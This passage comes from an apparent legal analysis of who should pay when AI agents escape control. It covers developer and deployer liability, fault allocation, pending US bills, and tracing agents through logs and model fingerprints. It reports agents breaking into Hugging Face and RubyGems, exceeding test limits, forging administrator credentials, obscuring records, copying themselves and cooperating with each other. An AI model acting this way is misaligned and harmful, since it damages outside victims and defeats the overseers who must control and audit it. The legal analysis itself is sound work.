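A strict-liability rule for escaped agents must specify who pays. In the clinic's case, the developer built the agent and the logistics company deployed it, so each would blame the other. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflicts over who pays now that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety.

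Whether the developer or the deployer should be liable depends on who could have prevented the escape, who profited from running the agent, and who can pay for the harm. Sometimes one company fits all three descriptions, but often they are split among several companies.

### Who runs the agent

The easiest case is a developer that tests its own agent. OpenAI set up the July test, switched off some of the safeguards, received the warnings and stood to benefit from the results. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) calls the testing environment "purportedly isolated", and OpenAI was responsible for making sure it was isolated. OpenAI could also afford to compensate Hugging Face. Since it was both developer and deployer, it would be liable whether the rule applied to developers or to deployers, as long as the rule covered agents that had not been sold.

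When a customer runs an agent that the developer hosts, as in the clinic's case, both companies could have prevented the escape. The developer can train the model to stay out of strangers' computers, monitor requests to its servers and cut off an account. The logistics company chooses the agent's task, which passwords to give it and which internet addresses it can reach. Both companies profit, the developer from fees and the logistics company from cheaper computing.

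Dickinson Wright adds two more possible parties, the vendor that packages a model as an agent product and the employee who starts the agent, sometimes without telling the IT or legal department. Neither the analyst nor a small vendor is likely to have $200,000.

Sometimes an outside firm sets up the test, as in the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. The firm was well placed to notice that the tests it had built were not closed off from the internet. But the developer can also check this, or refuse to supply a model for hacking tests until someone has shown that the network is closed off. The developer also gains the most from the test, because it learns what its model can do.

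Evaluation firms are usually much smaller than the developers that hire them. If only the evaluator were liable, a developer could send its most dangerous tests to a firm with few assets, and victims would recover little. The developer should therefore be liable to outsiders for harm caused by any test it commissions, and then recover what it can from the evaluator. In Rylands v Fletcher, a mill owner was similarly held liable when a reservoir built by his contractors flooded a neighbour's mine.

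This reasoning does not extend to tests that the developer neither commissioned nor controlled. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the internet. If the institute made that decision alone, it was the deployer and should be liable for the result. A public body that tests models for everyone's benefit might reasonably expect the government to cover the cost.

The last case is a stranger who downloads a published model, removes its safeguards and loses control of the agent he builds on it. He chose the tools and the task and kept any profit, but he may be impossible to identify or unable to pay. The developer can probably pay, but it lost the power to shut the model down when it published the weights. Making it pay for every later escape would amount to strict liability for publishing, and might end the free release of capable models. Some people would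 welcome that result, but legislators should decide on it openly, not bring it about through a rule on escapes. That rule should apply only to the stranger, and the developer should be liable only if it was negligent in releasing the model, even though many victims would then collect nothing.

### Developer, deployer or both

The hosted agent is the hardest of these cases because each company controls a different precaution. Suppose a break-in costs $200,000, filtering out suspicious requests would cost the developer $100 per job, and confining the agent to approved addresses would cost the logistics company $500.

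| Precautions | Cost per job | Chance of a break-in | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1% | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Developer's filter | $100 | 0.5% | $1,000 | $1,100 |
| Deployer's list of addresses | $500 | 0.4% | $800 | $1,300 |
| Both | $600 | 0.1% | $200 | $800 |

Using both precautions costs the least. If only the developer is liable, it installs the filter, but the logistics company has no reason to spend $500 on the list, and the total cost is $1,100. If only the logistics company is liable, it uses the list, but the developer skips the filter, and the total cost is $1,300.

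Splitting the damages equally does not solve the problem. Once the filter is in place, expected damages are $1,000 without the list and $200 with it. The logistics company would therefore bear $500 without the list and $600 with it, $500 for the list itself and $100 for its half of the damages, so it leaves out the list.

Dividing liability by fault works better. Suppose that if only one company skips a sensible precaution, it pays all the damages, and if both are careful, they split the damages equally. The logistics company now faces $1,000 without the list and $600 with it, so it uses the list. The developer faces $800 without the filter and $200 with it, so it installs the filter.

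Joint and several liability with contribution can produce this result. Each defendant owes the victim the whole loss, and a defendant that pays more than its share can recover the excess from the others. If a court finds the developer 60% responsible and the logistics company 40%, the clinic can collect its full $200,000 from either. If the developer pays, it can claim $80,000 from the logistics company.

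This brings back the question of reasonable care, which strict liability was supposed to avoid, but only between the two companies, which have the logs and engineers needed to examine it. The clinic does not have to wait for them to resolve their dispute before it receives compensation.

The main objection to joint and several liability is that a company with a small share of responsibility may have to pay a bankrupt company's share too. If the logistics company goes bankrupt, the developer must also pay its $80,000. Many American states have restricted joint and several liability for this reason. But if each company owed only its own share, the clinic would lose the $80,000 instead, although it chose neither company. The developer at least chose its customer and could have asked for proof that the customer could pay.

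Another possibility is to hold whoever controls an agent liable, much as the keeper of an animal is liable because he owns or possesses it. This would cover OpenAI for its own tests, both companies in the clinic's case, and the stranger who modified a published model. But if "control" meant the power to stop the agent at the moment of harm, nobody would be liable for a complete copy that had escaped everyone's control. A company might also avoid liability by monitoring its agents less closely. Liability should therefore fall on everyone who had the power to set the agent's limits before it escaped, whether or not they used that power. Each would owe the victim the whole loss and could then seek contribution from the others.

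### "Solely responsible" clauses

Companies can change this division by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest builders of AI agents has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The law firm notes that this shifts liability towards customers while Congress is considering making developers pay.

Such a clause can stop the logistics company from recovering its own losses from the developer. If the company has also promised to indemnify the developer, it must reimburse the developer for what it pays outsiders. But a contract binds only its parties. The clinic never agreed to the developer's terms, so it can still sue the developer if the law gives it a claim.

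The clause therefore determines which company ultimately bears the cost, up to the amount the customer can pay. Suppose the developer pays the clinic $200,000, and the logistics company has promised to reimburse the developer but has only $50,000. The developer recovers $50,000 and bears the other $150,000. If the clinic could sue only the logistics company, the clinic would bear that $150,000.

In principle, the companies could agree to take both precautions under any liability rule. If only the developer were liable, the list of addresses would reduce its expected damages from $1,000 to $200 per job. The developer could offer customers that used the list a discount between $500 and $800, and both sides would gain. This works only if the developer can check that customers use the list.

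Under a "solely responsible" clause, the logistics company would instead have to pay the developer to install a filter the company cannot inspect, against a danger the developer understands better. A large customer might manage this, but a small one probably has to accept the standard terms or find another supplier. A developer that passes on all its liability then has little reason to install the filter, at least as long as its customers can pay the damages. This is a good argument for limiting such clauses even though they do not bind victims.

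### An agent on a frolic of its own

A nightclub does not have to pay when its bouncer leaves his post to attack a rival. American courts call this kind of departure from the job a frolic. But an employer remains liable for a detour, which is a small departure, such as a delivery driver taking a longer route to buy lunch.

*Acting with AI*, by Yiheng Yao of Stanford University, applies this distinction to AI agents, treating the user as the employer. An agent "drifts" when it replaces its user's goal with one the user never endorsed. The user is then no longer liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a design defect because it built an agent that could change its goal without checking with anyone. Weil's comparison instead treats the company running the agent as the employer.

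To identify drift, a court would examine the agent's log for a goal that a person had set and a chain of declared subgoals and actions connecting that goal to the harmful step. If there is no such chain, the agent has drifted. The court would also check whether the agent had permission for the step, and whether it should have asked for confirmation first because the step was irreversible or affected third parties.

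An agent that uses forbidden means to reach its assigned goal has not drifted. Yao gives the example of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent agreed to a 24,000 Swiss franc sponsorship while he slept. Yao compares such a user to someone who hires an independent contractor, specifies only the result, and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Liability should instead fall on the developer or deployer that gave the agent unconstrained abilities.

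The clinic's case belongs in this category, because the agent broke in to get the cheap computing power that the analyst had requested. The attack on Hugging Face probably does too, since the agents were trying to score well on a test. Strict liability for drift would therefore miss the best-documented escape, though it would cover a copy that stayed on the clinic's server to keep itself running after the forecasting job had ended.

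The contractor comparison also does not settle the clinic's hardest question, which is whether the developer or the logistics company should be liable. The developer built the agent's tools and the logistics company chose its permissions, so both helped create its abilities.

Existing law offers little support for the employee comparison. Dickinson Wright notes that the Restatement (Third) of Agency treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, and concludes that a business cannot claim its AI agent went off on a frolic, meaning that it acted for its own purposes rather than the business's. A court may also draw the wrong conclusions from the agent's log. Anthropic's experience suggests this risk, since it retreated from its first claims about what Claude believed.

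The framework would be more useful for dividing the cost between companies after the victim has been paid. Under it, developers should make agents ask for confirmation before high-risk actions and check periodically that they are still pursuing the user's goal. A developer that left out these features could bear a larger share of the cost. If the logistics company had knowingly switched off the confirmation requests, its share would rise.

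### The bills in Congress

Four federal proposals would divide liability in different ways. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. Senator Marsha Blackburn released the Trump America AI Act as a discussion draft in March 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The other two proposals followed the summer's escapes. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026), and Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act six days later (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

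| Proposal | Who would be liable | Must the victim prove fault? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers; deployers that substantially modify or intentionally misuse a system; other deployers if the developer cannot answer for the harm | Not for a dangerously defective product; yes for careless design or inadequate warnings | Introduced September 2025 |
| Trump America AI Act | Developers; deployers that substantially modify or intentionally misuse a system | Depends on the claim, since the draft includes both negligence and strict liability | Discussion draft, not yet introduced on 20 March 2026 |
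| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators | Yes | Introduced October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Not confirmed | Draft released October 2026 |

None of them had become law by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright wrote that there was still no federal statute on liability for AI agents. Congress had been out of session since before the midterm elections, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported in mid-October.

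Section 101 of the AI LEAD Act would make a developer strictly liable even if it "exercised all possible care". The victim would have to prove that the system was in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition "at the time of sale or distribution", and that the defect caused the harm. OpenAI had never sold or distributed the research model behind most of the July attack, so Hugging Face would probably have no strict-liability claim over it. OpenAI does sell GPT-5.6 Sol, but if Hugging Face sued over the agents built on it, OpenAI could reply that it had not sold that model with the test's reduced safeguards. A claim for careless design has the same difficulty, because the victim must show that a safer alternative was available at the time of sale or distribution.

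The bill is more helpful on the type of loss, because it covers financial injury as well as property damage. The clinic would not have to argue that a wiped disk is a damaged object. However, section 301 gives the right to sue to attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. In Mohamad v Palestinian Authority (2012), the US Supreme Court read "individual" in another statute to mean only a human being. If courts read this bill the same way, an incorporated clinic could not sue. This may be a drafting mistake, since the bill defines a claimant as any person, counts companies as persons, and refers to harm to a "business or consumer" in the headings of sections 101 and 102.

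The logistics company would normally owe nothing. Using an agent as its developer intended is neither modification nor misuse, and a court would have to dismiss the company from the case if the developer was in court and able to pay. As in the example of the two precautions, the company would then have little reason to spend $500 on a list of addresses.

If the developer is bankrupt or outside the court's jurisdiction, section 302 lets the victim claim from the deployer everything the developer would have owed. The deployer may then seek reimbursement from the developer, but is unlikely to recover much if the developer is bankrupt. This gives businesses a reason to buy agents from developers that can pay.

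If the deployer was also at fault, it and the developer may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". This phrase is puzzling because joint and several liability normally makes each defendant liable for the whole loss. If courts limited each company's liability to its own portion, a victim would bear a bankrupt deployer's share of the loss.

Section 201 would make contract terms unenforceable if they waive rights or unreasonably limit liability under the bill. A customer could use it to challenge a "solely responsible" clause, though courts would have to decide what counts as unreasonable. The sponsors' summary, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee as *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, says the law would apply to suits filed after its enactment even if the harm happened earlier,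 so victims of the 2026 escapes could try to use it.

The bill would not hold open-weight developers strictly liable for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification" of their models. But a change does not count as one if the developer authorised it or could reasonably have anticipated it. Developers know that users can cheaply remove a published model's safeguards. Oddly, the more often users do this, the harder it could become for a developer to use the exception. The Future of Life Institute's model state bill on product liability (2026) includes a similar exception for AI models that a third party has "substantially altered".

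Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act follows much the same pattern. According to Barnes & Thornburg, developers would face claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, while deployers that substantially modify or intentionally misuse a system would be liable as if they were developers. If a developer and a deployer both contributed to the harm, they would be jointly and severally liable. Contract terms that unreasonably limited liability would be unenforceable. The draft would also cover financial harm. Developers of advanced AI would have to take part in federal safety evaluations or face fines of at least $1 million a day.

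The AI Agent Accountability Act would make both operators and developers liable, but only if they were at fault. Hawley's principle for AI companies, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, sounds more like strict liability: "if you break it, you pay for it." A later MeriTalk article reports that the bill would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to an operator that knowingly runs an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Murphy said that the heads of big AI companies could go to prison.

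The bill's liability standard for developers resembles negligence. It would still help victims, because the present Act does not cover carelessness. The clinic could argue that published tests gave the developer reason to know what its agent could do, and then focus on the missing safeguards. If the safeguards were reasonable and failed anyway, the developer would owe nothing under the bill.

It is less clear whose recklessness matters for an operator. Hawley wrote before the announcement that users should be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way", which suggests that a court should ask whether the operator was reckless. On that reading, the logistics company would probably escape liability if all it did was leave out the list of addresses, because recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. If the bill instead refers to the agent's recklessness, even a careful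 operator might have to pay, and judges would have to decide whether a program can be reckless.

**The CLAIM Act.** Wu reports that Trahan's draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, likewise describes it as a way for people harmed by AI to claim damages from developers. Third parties such as the clinic are the ones who need a new claim. But making it easier to sue could mean removing the need to prove fault, or it could just mean making fault easier to prove, which wouldn't help the victim of a careful developer.

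## Tracing the harm back to its origin

The clinic can collect its $200,000 from the developer or the logistics company only if it can identify them. It has to establish attribution, the factual question of which agent wiped the disk and who ran it, and legal causation, whether that operator is legally responsible for this particular loss. Strict liability removes neither requirement, and so far attribution has been harder for victims to establish.

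### How Hugging Face and OpenAI matched their records

Hugging Face disclosed its breach on 16 July 2026 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged odd activity in Artifactory, the internal service from which its test agents downloaded software packages. OpenAI staff did not yet connect this activity with the breach at Hugging Face.

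OpenAI's responders made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials in files they had saved from an outside storage account the agents had been using. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with its own break-in. Its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account.

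A court would find this evidence persuasive because each company had gathered its records separately. The credentials alone would prove less, since several intruders can hold the same password, and one agent had found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset. The server address and the storage account are much harder to attribute to another intruder. OpenAI also announced that its agents were responsible, and American courts generally admit a company's own statements as evidence against it.

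It was harder to tell the agents apart because OpenAI had given them shared credentials for Artifactory. A login record there did not identify an individual agent. In its report, OpenAI still attributes some steps to the internal research model and others to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face would not need to know which agent took which step in order to sue, because OpenAI ran them all. It would need to know if the statute covered only models offered for sale, or if the agents had belonged to different customers.

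Outsiders have had little chance to check OpenAI's account. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms of the METR and Redwood inquiry and confined it to the week of the attack. Hjalmar Wijk of METR said that the AI tools his team used to analyse the agents' activity were "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning. A court should therefore be wary of any AI-written summary of an agent's logs that no person has checked against the original logs.

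### The RubyGems packages

On 11 and 12 May 2026, somebody uploaded more than 2,000 packages to the software library RubyGems. Security companies were puzzled because the packages collected publicly available documents from British local government websites. Four months later, on 11 September, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) concluded in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that OpenAI's agents had written the packages. The three researchers had no access to OpenAI's records and based their analysis on the public packages.

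They had three main pieces of evidence:

- A program that detects AI-written text classed the packages they checked as entirely AI-generated. This suggests that an AI wrote them, but not whose AI it was.
- Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and fifteen gave "oai" as their author. Anyone could have typed that.
- The packages behaved like agents that had taken over a German wiki in May, which OpenAI had confirmed were its own. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) reports that 1,397 packages mentioned a web-retrieval service that the wiki agents used heavily.

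The programmer Simon Willison finds the similarity to the wiki agents the most convincing evidence (Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*). He is probably right, because an impostor would have had to imitate agents that almost nobody knew about. The wiki agents' first known attempt to edit a public wiki was on 11 May, the day the flood of packages began, and the researchers did not publish their account of these agents until September.

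OpenAI's lawyers would have had one good answer, which is that the closest overlap, 49 files that both groups of agents had fetched, involves packages from June. The packages from the May attack fetched different files, though of a similar kind and by the same methods. Even so, the evidence as a whole would probably have met the civil standard of proof.

The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* reports that OpenAI then confirmed its agents had used RubyGems, but said they did so "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". The admission makes the earlier argument about whose agents they were unnecessary, but it doesn't settle everything they did. The researchers say the agents also tried to steal users' access keys. RubyGems found no evidence that they succeeded, and said it could not determine whether AI agents had made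 the packages at all. If RubyGems sued over the attempted theft, it would have to prove the attempt from the code.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, the researchers understand that OpenAI never told RubyGems it was responsible for the attack. Willison thinks OpenAI either still could not find the attack in its own logs or knew about it and kept quiet. Neither explanation is reassuring for other victims, who may depend on an operator to come forward as OpenAI did in July.

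There may be many such victims. NPR reports that OpenAI has admitted to California 80-odd losses of control, more than it has disclosed publicly and more than outsiders have found. Some of these may have harmed nobody. Mediafax's *Imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT au ajuns în afara platformei* reports that the research laboratory Transluce found agents, apparently OpenAI's, behaving suspiciously on American government websites, but could not attribute all the activity directly to the company.

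### Logs and agent identifiers

An operator's log is usually the best evidence of what an agent did. *Acting with AI* would make it the main evidence in court, because a user's intentions are hard to prove and nobody can yet read a model's reasons reliably from its internal workings. Identifying whose agent caused the harm requires less from a log than proving intentions or reasons. If the logistics company's log shows a connection to the clinic's address at 2:14 a.m., and the clinic's server recorded a login from the company at the same moment, the clinic can identify the company as the defendant.

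The log helps only if it covers the route the agent took. OpenAI had designed its network controls partly to avoid "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions", but the agents found their own way out through Artifactory. Agents may also corrupt the records. In July some of them obtained a signing key and forged an administrator's pass that Artifactory accepted, and responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. A log entry showing that an administrator changed a file therefore does not prove that a person did. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government websites*, forensic analysts in a separate investigation of OpenAI's agents found access records deleted or inaccessible but could not establish that the agents meant to hide anything. Operators can reduce these problems by copying every log to a separate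 system that agents cannot alter.

Agent identifiers would let outsiders trace an agent without first seeing the operator's log. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) discusses technical systems for tying actions to particular agents and their users. An operator could, for example, attach a digital signature to every request its agents send. The clinic's server would store the signature, and the clinic could use it to look up the operator.

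This works well for agents that stay within the system. An agent that logs in with a stolen password, as OpenAI's agents did when they first got into Hugging Face, looks like the password's owner. The operator could instead sign all traffic automatically as it leaves the network, but traffic that left by an unknown route would still be unsigned. A complete copy on the clinic's server would be even harder to trace, because its requests would carry the clinic's address and not the company's.

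### Fingerprints and recovered weights

Investigators can use the model weights in a complete copy to trace its origin. Further training usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a modified model still resembles the one it came from. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) compared 21 published models in 210 pairs and correctly identified every pair with a common origin. It also introduced a test that still works after someone has retrained individual layers of a model from scratch.

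These tests need both sets of weights. If the suspected original is a commercial model, only its developer has the weights, and a court would probably have to appoint a neutral expert to compare the two sets in confidence.

Investigators who can query a model but cannot inspect its internals have to compare its answers with those of known models. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena tested this method on more than 600 models. Between 90% and 95% of the matches it reported were correct, and it identified 80% to 90% of the models that were derived from another. The models they tested were much smaller than the ones that have escaped.

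Error rates like these can mislead a court if investigators test many suspects. Suppose a test recognises the true source 85% of the time and wrongly matches an unrelated model 2% of the time. If exactly one of n candidates is the true source, the proportion of matches that are correct is about

0.85 / (0.85 + 0.02 × (n − 1))

About 91% of matches are correct with five candidates, but only 46% are with 50. A match among 50 candidates would therefore not be enough alone to show that the defendant's model was more likely than not the source. The clinic should narrow the list with other evidence before running the test.

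A determined criminal could also disguise a model. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery et al., 2025) describes attacks that completely defeated ten recently proposed fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful.

Even a perfect fingerprint identifies only the model, and thousands of companies may be running it. If the developer hosts the model, the clinic can ask for the developer's logs and look for the customer whose agent contacted its server. A practical argument for making the developer liable alongside the deployer is that the clinic could sue as soon as it had identified the model. If anyone can download the model, there may be no such logs, and the developer probably isn't responsible. At grade 2, where the agent leaves only a small program behind, there are no weights to test, so investigators have to rely on the sort of clues that gave away the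 RubyGems agents.

### When the operator holds the only records

The clinic can start a case without knowing the operator's name. American courts often let a claimant sue an unnamed "Doe" defendant and then demand account records from the hosting company whose address appears in the server's logs. English courts can order an innocent intermediary to identify a wrongdoer, a power that dates from Norwich Pharmacal v Customs and Excise (1974). Either method may fail to identify the operator. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face partly through an application that belonged to a customer of the cloud service Modal, so an address alone could have led to another victim.

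Once the clinic has a likely defendant, it needs the defendant's logs. In American federal courts, a company must preserve relevant records from the time it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it fails to take reasonable steps and electronic records are lost for good, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge order measures to offset the harm to the other side. But the judge must find that the company meant to deprive its opponent of the records before telling the jury to presume they were unfavourable to the company.

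This leaves a gap. A company that routinely deletes its agents' logs after 30 days and hears from the clinic on the fortieth day has probably broken no rule, and a company that never kept logs has nothing to preserve.

A formal demand prevents some of this by putting the company on notice. According to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*, the demand that state attorneys general sent to OpenAI covers the July attack, any earlier case, and the notes that agents left for later versions of themselves. But preserving records does not guarantee access to them. California says it has struggled to get OpenAI's records even with subpoenas, and a clinic would have less power to obtain them.

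A strict-liability statute should therefore specify which logs operators must keep and for how long. It should also shift the burden of proof to an operator that has not kept them, but only if other evidence, such as an address or a fingerprint, points to its agents. Without that condition, a small company with poor records could have to pay for harm caused by another operator's escaped agent.

*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) goes further and proposes that, where nobody can attribute an outcome, strict liability or no-fault schemes for whole enterprises or sectors should replace the inquiry into causation. Its main concern is how to separate a person's contribution from a machine's. Ordinary strict liability already deals with that problem in the clinic's case, because the clinic need not show whether the analyst's request or the agent's own choice led to the break-in.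 But the clinic must still find out whose agent it was. Only an industry-wide fund could pay a victim who has no defendant, and careful operators would then help pay for the harm that careless ones cause.

### But-for causation and the scope of the risk

Suppose the clinic has traced the agent to the logistics company. In negligence, the clinic might still fail the but-for test because the agent had other ways onto the server. Strict liability does not depend on a missing precaution, so the natural comparison is with a world in which the agent never escaped. The other ways onto the server then make no difference, and the clinic would fail the test only if it would have lost the records anyway, for instance because the disk was about to break down.

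The but-for test is too broad. The records would also have survived if the server had never been built, but nobody thinks its manufacturer should pay. Courts therefore limit liability to harm that results from the risks that justified it, which is why the mink farmer in Foster v Preston Mill lost his claim over the blasting. A rule on escapes is meant to cover an agent that enters a stranger's computer and deletes files. If the clinic's technician crashes his car on the way to repair the server, the escape is a but-for cause of the crash, but the crash is outside the scope of the risk.

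The result can depend on how precisely the court describes the risk. *Acting with AI* points out that neither a developer nor a user can predict the particular steps an agent will take. It also cites Anat Lior's answer that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class, even if nobody could have foreseen a specific one. The paper accepts that this helps establish a duty of care but says it does not show how to divide fault among several parties. The general description is enough for the clinic, because the companies can argue over their shares after they have paid.

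A later act by somebody else may still break the chain of causation. Under section 522 of the Restatement (Second), a person who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity is liable even if the harm comes about through the unexpected act of a third person, as long as that act was innocent, negligent or reckless. The section does not list deliberate acts. The Washington Supreme Court was more lenient in Klein, saying that an unforeseeable act could excuse the defendant, and English law lets a defendant under Rylands use the act of a stranger as a defence.

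### A second-generation copy

Suppose the copy on the clinic's server copies itself to a pharmacy, and the second copy deletes the pharmacy's stock records. Without the first escape, the pharmacy would still have them. Self-propagation is also one of the main dangers a rule on escapes would address, so the harm is within the scope of the risk. The law treats the first copy as a thing, so its copying itself to the pharmacy is not the act of a third person.

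The logistics company might blame the clinic for failing to notice the copy for three weeks. At worst the clinic was negligent, and under section 522 that would not excuse the company. The clinic might have to contribute if it knew about the copy and did nothing.

The pharmacy's main difficulty is proving that its copy came from the clinic. All the copies have the same weights, so a fingerprint can show that the two copies are the same model, but not that one came from the other. The pharmacy would need records of the transfer, or passwords and settings that the copy carried with it. Much of that evidence is on the clinic's server, and the clinic may erase it while rushing to reopen. Victims should save an image of the disk before they clean it. OpenAI did something similar on 5 July, when it took the compromised Artifactory system offline but preserved its storage.

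### A copy altered by a criminal

Next, a criminal finds the copy on the clinic's server, strips out its remaining safeguards and orders it to lock a hospital's files for ransom. The but-for test is no longer easy to meet, because he might have done the same with a model that anyone can download. The escape made a difference to the hospital only if he needed this model's unusual skill at hacking.

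His crime was also deliberate, so section 522 does not settle the case. The hospital's best precedent is probably Yukon Equipment v Fireman's Fund (1978), in which thieves blew up a store of explosives in Alaska, apparently to hide what they had taken. The state's supreme court ruled that the companies responsible for the store were strictly liable, because an explosion was exactly the danger of storing explosives there. A model trained to break into computers carries a comparable danger of misuse. The logistics company would reply that the thieves set off the explosives where they found them, whereas this criminal rebuilt the agent and chose its target.

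It makes sense to base strict liability on what the criminal added. If he only restarted a dormant copy, which then went on breaking into servers as before, the harm still comes from the original danger and the company should pay. If he gave it a new task, the harm is mostly his doing, and strict liability would make the company pay for a crime it had no part in. The hospital could still sue the company for negligence if the company had been careless and could have foreseen that someone would misuse an escaped copy. If the company had been careful, the hospital could sue only the criminal, who may never be found.

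### A missed security update

In the last version, the clinic had ignored a security update that would have kept the agent out, so that failure is also a but-for cause of the loss. Most harm has several such causes, so this does not excuse the company, but it may reduce the award. Under section 524 of the Restatement (Second), ordinary carelessness by the victim did not matter in a strict-liability case; only a victim who knowingly and unreasonably exposed himself to the danger lost his claim. The Restatement (Third) instead reduces the damages by the victim's share of responsibility.

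The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI argues that people who rely on computers should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. This is a good argument against expecting a clinic to hire a security team, but it is weaker when the protection was a free update that the clinic needed anyway against human hackers.

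The victim may also have had no update to install. Willison notes that the flaw agents used in May to try to steal keys from RubyGems remained unpatched for more than two months. As agents get better at finding unknown flaws, operators will less often be able to blame the victim for failing to install an update.

### Several possible sources

Sometimes the evidence shows that the agent came from one of a few operators, but not which one. Courts have relaxed the rules of proof for some victims in this position, but none of the leading cases closely matches that of an escaped agent.

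In Summers v Tice (1948), two hunters fired carelessly in the direction of a third man. A pellet hit him in the eye, and he could not tell who had fired it. The California Supreme Court held both hunters liable for the whole injury unless one could prove that he had not caused it. This rule would help the clinic if agents from two companies had both been loose on its server and only one of them deleted the files. It would help less if only one company's agent had escaped and the clinic could not tell which company's it was, because both hunters had fired, whereas one of the companies would not have had an agent loose at all.

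Sindell v Abbott Laboratories (1980) concerned DES, a drug for pregnant women that harmed some of their daughters years later. Judith Sindell did not know which of the many manufacturers had made the pills her mother took. The California Supreme Court let her sue companies that together had supplied a substantial share of the market, and made each liable for damages in proportion to its market share unless it could show that it had not made those pills. The rule is fair over many cases if the products are equally dangerous, because each manufacturer then pays for about as much harm as it caused. Agents are not equally dangerous, even when they run on the same model, because operators give them different tools and permissions. A market-share rule would make a careful operator pay the same as a careless one with the same market share. Other American courts have seldom extended Sindell beyond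 DES.

In Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services (2002), workers had breathed in asbestos dust at several jobs and later developed mesothelioma, a cancer. Medical science could not show which employer's dust had caused the disease. The House of Lords held that it was enough for a worker to prove that an employer had wrongfully and materially increased the risk. English judges have kept this exception narrow, and an operator would point out that the clinic's problem is access to evidence rather than a limit of science. Somebody's log probably recorded which agent deleted the files, even if the clinic cannot obtain it.

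The clinic may not need any of these exceptions if the agents worked together. Redwood Research reports that some of OpenAI's agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. If two companies' agents worked together like this, both companies would have contributed to a single break-in, and the clinic could rely on the ordinary English rule on material contribution or its American equivalents.

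When only one of several operators can be responsible, the law must either hold one operator liable for the whole loss or divide the loss among them. Suppose a break-in causes a $10 million loss, and the evidence points to three possible operators with different probabilities of being responsible.

| Operator | Probability that its agent did it | Pays on the balance of probabilities | Pays under proportional liability |
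|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | $10m | $6m |
| B | 30% | $0 | $3m |
| C | 10% | $0 | $1m |

Under the ordinary standard of proof, A pays for all the harm, despite a 40% chance that it caused none of it. Over ten cases like this, A would pay $100 million for about $60 million of harm, while B and C would pay nothing for the other $40 million and would have little reason to be more careful. If the probabilities were instead 45%, 35% and 20%, the victim would get nothing, because no operator would be more likely than not to be responsible.

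A court might not accept even the 60% if it came only from statistics. In Smith v Rapid Transit (1945), a bus forced a woman's car off the road in Massachusetts. The defendant was the only company licensed to run a bus line on that street, but the court held that this was not enough to show the bus was the defendant's. Evidence about the particular break-in, such as an address or a fragment of code, would carry more weight than A's market share.

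Under proportional liability, each operator pays the loss multiplied by the probability that it was responsible. If the probabilities are accurate, each pays on average for the harm it causes, and the victim recovers in full as long as all three can pay. However, C has to pay $1 million for harm it almost certainly did not cause. The victim also has to sue three companies instead of one, and loses $3 million if B is bankrupt or unidentified.

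Proportional liability also gives innocent operators a reason to keep good logs. Under the balance-of-probabilities standard, B already pays nothing, so it gains nothing by opening its records. Under proportional liability, B can save $3 million by proving that its agents were elsewhere. The probabilities for A and C then rise to 60/70 and 10/70, or about 86% and 14%, and A's bill rises to about $8.6 million. If C can clear itself too, only A is left. A guilty operator would still prefer to withhold its log, since disclosure would raise its bill to the full $10 million, so the duty to keep logs would have to come with a power to inspect them.

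## Whether the risk can be insured

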